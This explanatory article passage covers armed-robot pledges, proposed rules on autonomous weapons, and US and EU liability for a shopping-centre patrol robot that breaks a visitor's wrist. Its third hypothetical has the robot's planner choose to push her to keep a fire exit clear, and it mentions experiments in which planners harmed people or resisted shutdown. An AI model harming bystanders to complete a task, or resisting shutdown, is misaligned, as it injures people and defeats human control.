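That October, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other robotics companies had pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses where possible. The pledge is not a law, and its signatories have limited control over a robot once they have sold it. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military.

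Massachusetts legislators tried to turn the pledge into law. A 2023 bill, which Boston Dynamics supported, would have banned selling or using robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the armed forces and bomb squads. It did not pass in that session.

The most detailed recent federal proposal concerns the armed forces. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes as broadly supportive of autonomous weapons. The draft would still require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a means of intervening or ending an operation, and fail-safes that allow manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record how weapons select targets and collect data on failures and near misses. The House version is less specific. Like section 163, these provisions depend on the final defence bill, and they would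 not bind a city police force. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its existing directive on autonomous weapons, so the current military rules may also change.

### One injury, three causes

Suppose a patrol robot in a shopping centre knocks a visitor down and breaks her wrist, which costs her $60,000. The shopping centre leases the robot on terms like the K5's, under which the manufacturer keeps legal title and updates the software.

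In the United States, a person injured by a security robot could sue for negligence, a product defect, or both, mostly under state law. To prove negligence, she must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. If the robot departed from its intended design, she can claim a defect without proving carelessness. If she blames the design itself, many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Courts generally apply product liability law to companies that lease out goods as well as to sellers.

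Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person harmed by a security robot in a shopping centre would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the robots patrolling today remain under rules from 1985, which left the status of software unclear. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, not the businesses that use a product, so a claim against the shopping centre would depend on each country's negligence law.

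| Cause of the injury | Likely to pay in the United States | Likely to pay in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A fault delays the brakes | Manufacturer; also the centre if it ignored warnings | Manufacturer |
| An intruder takes control | Manufacturer if the attack was foreseeable; the centre if its own security was careless; the intruder if anyone finds him | Manufacturer if poor security made the robot defective; otherwise the centre, if negligent, or the intruder |
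| The planner chooses to push her | Manufacturer if a safer design was available; the centre if it used the robot carelessly | Manufacturer, if the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect |

The fault is the easiest case. If the brakes failed because of a bug in every unit, an American court would treat the bug as a design defect, while a badly fitted part in one robot would be a manufacturing defect. In the EU, a court can presume that a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A robot that drives into someone standing still would probably qualify.

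If an intruder took over the robot and it injured a visitor, an American manufacturer would argue that the intruder's crime caused the injury. That argument is weak if better security should have prevented exactly that crime. A company that had known for months about a published flaw could hardly call an attack through it unforeseeable. The new EU directive is stricter. A manufacturer whose defective product contributed to the injury cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the intruder. It also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the flaw emerged after the sale if it could have supplied a security update and did not. However, if the intruder used a password that a guard had left on a desk, the robot may not have been defective, and the visitor's best claim would then be against the shopping centre.

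In the third case, suppose the centre told the robot to keep a fire exit clear. The visitor was standing in front of it, and the planner selected pushing her as the quickest way to obey. The robot had not malfunctioned, and nobody had ordered it to push her. Her American lawyer would look for a safer design, such as a governor that blocked pushing or a limit on how hard the robot could press against people. The manufacturer might reply that nobody could have predicted this particular decision. But negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a strong robot ordered to clear a doorway might obviously push someone.

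The EU directive also covers this defence. Courts have to consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. In many EU countries the manufacturer could still try to prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Published experiments in which planners harmed people or resisted shutdown make that harder to prove each year.

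### Do self-directed machines leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for what they can control and foresee, and that nobody can fully control or foresee what a machine will do after it has learned from experience. The pushing robot looks like an example, since neither the engineers nor the shopping centre chose the push.

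The argument is mostly wrong about who pays. People and companies can be liable for their decisions to design, sell or use a machine, whether or not anyone foresaw its next movement. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot avoid paying for a bite by saying that the dog chose to bite. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The jury assigned the other two thirds to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Neither American nor EU law allows anyone to sue the robot itself, so a company cannot transfer its liability to the machine.

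The law still has gaps. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind or serious carelessness, and when a robot acting on its own injures someone, perhaps nobody had either. In a civil case, an American court could find neither negligence nor a defect if the manufacturer used the safest design available and the shopping centre supervised the robot well. The injured visitor would then bear the cost herself. If the owner is a police force, legal immunities may also block a claim that would succeed against a shopping centre. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

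For most victims, proof is the harder problem. If the visitor has a 50% chance of winning $60,000, her claim is worth $30,000 on average. If her experts would charge $40,000 to work out why the planner made the robot push her, suing makes no financial sense, even though somebody may be liable. The manufacturer and the centre can each blame the other while she pays for the investigation. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. American courts can order disclosure too, but the victim usually has to pay her own experts.

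Identifying the cause then depends on the robot's records, since the push looks the same whatever caused it. The Machinery Regulation will require some machines to log safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but the data is meant for national authorities to inspect, not for victims to use. An intruder may also be able to delete the logs. A shopping centre that wants to know whom to hold responsible should therefore have the logs copied, as the robot writes them, to a computer that neither the robot nor its manufacturer can alter.
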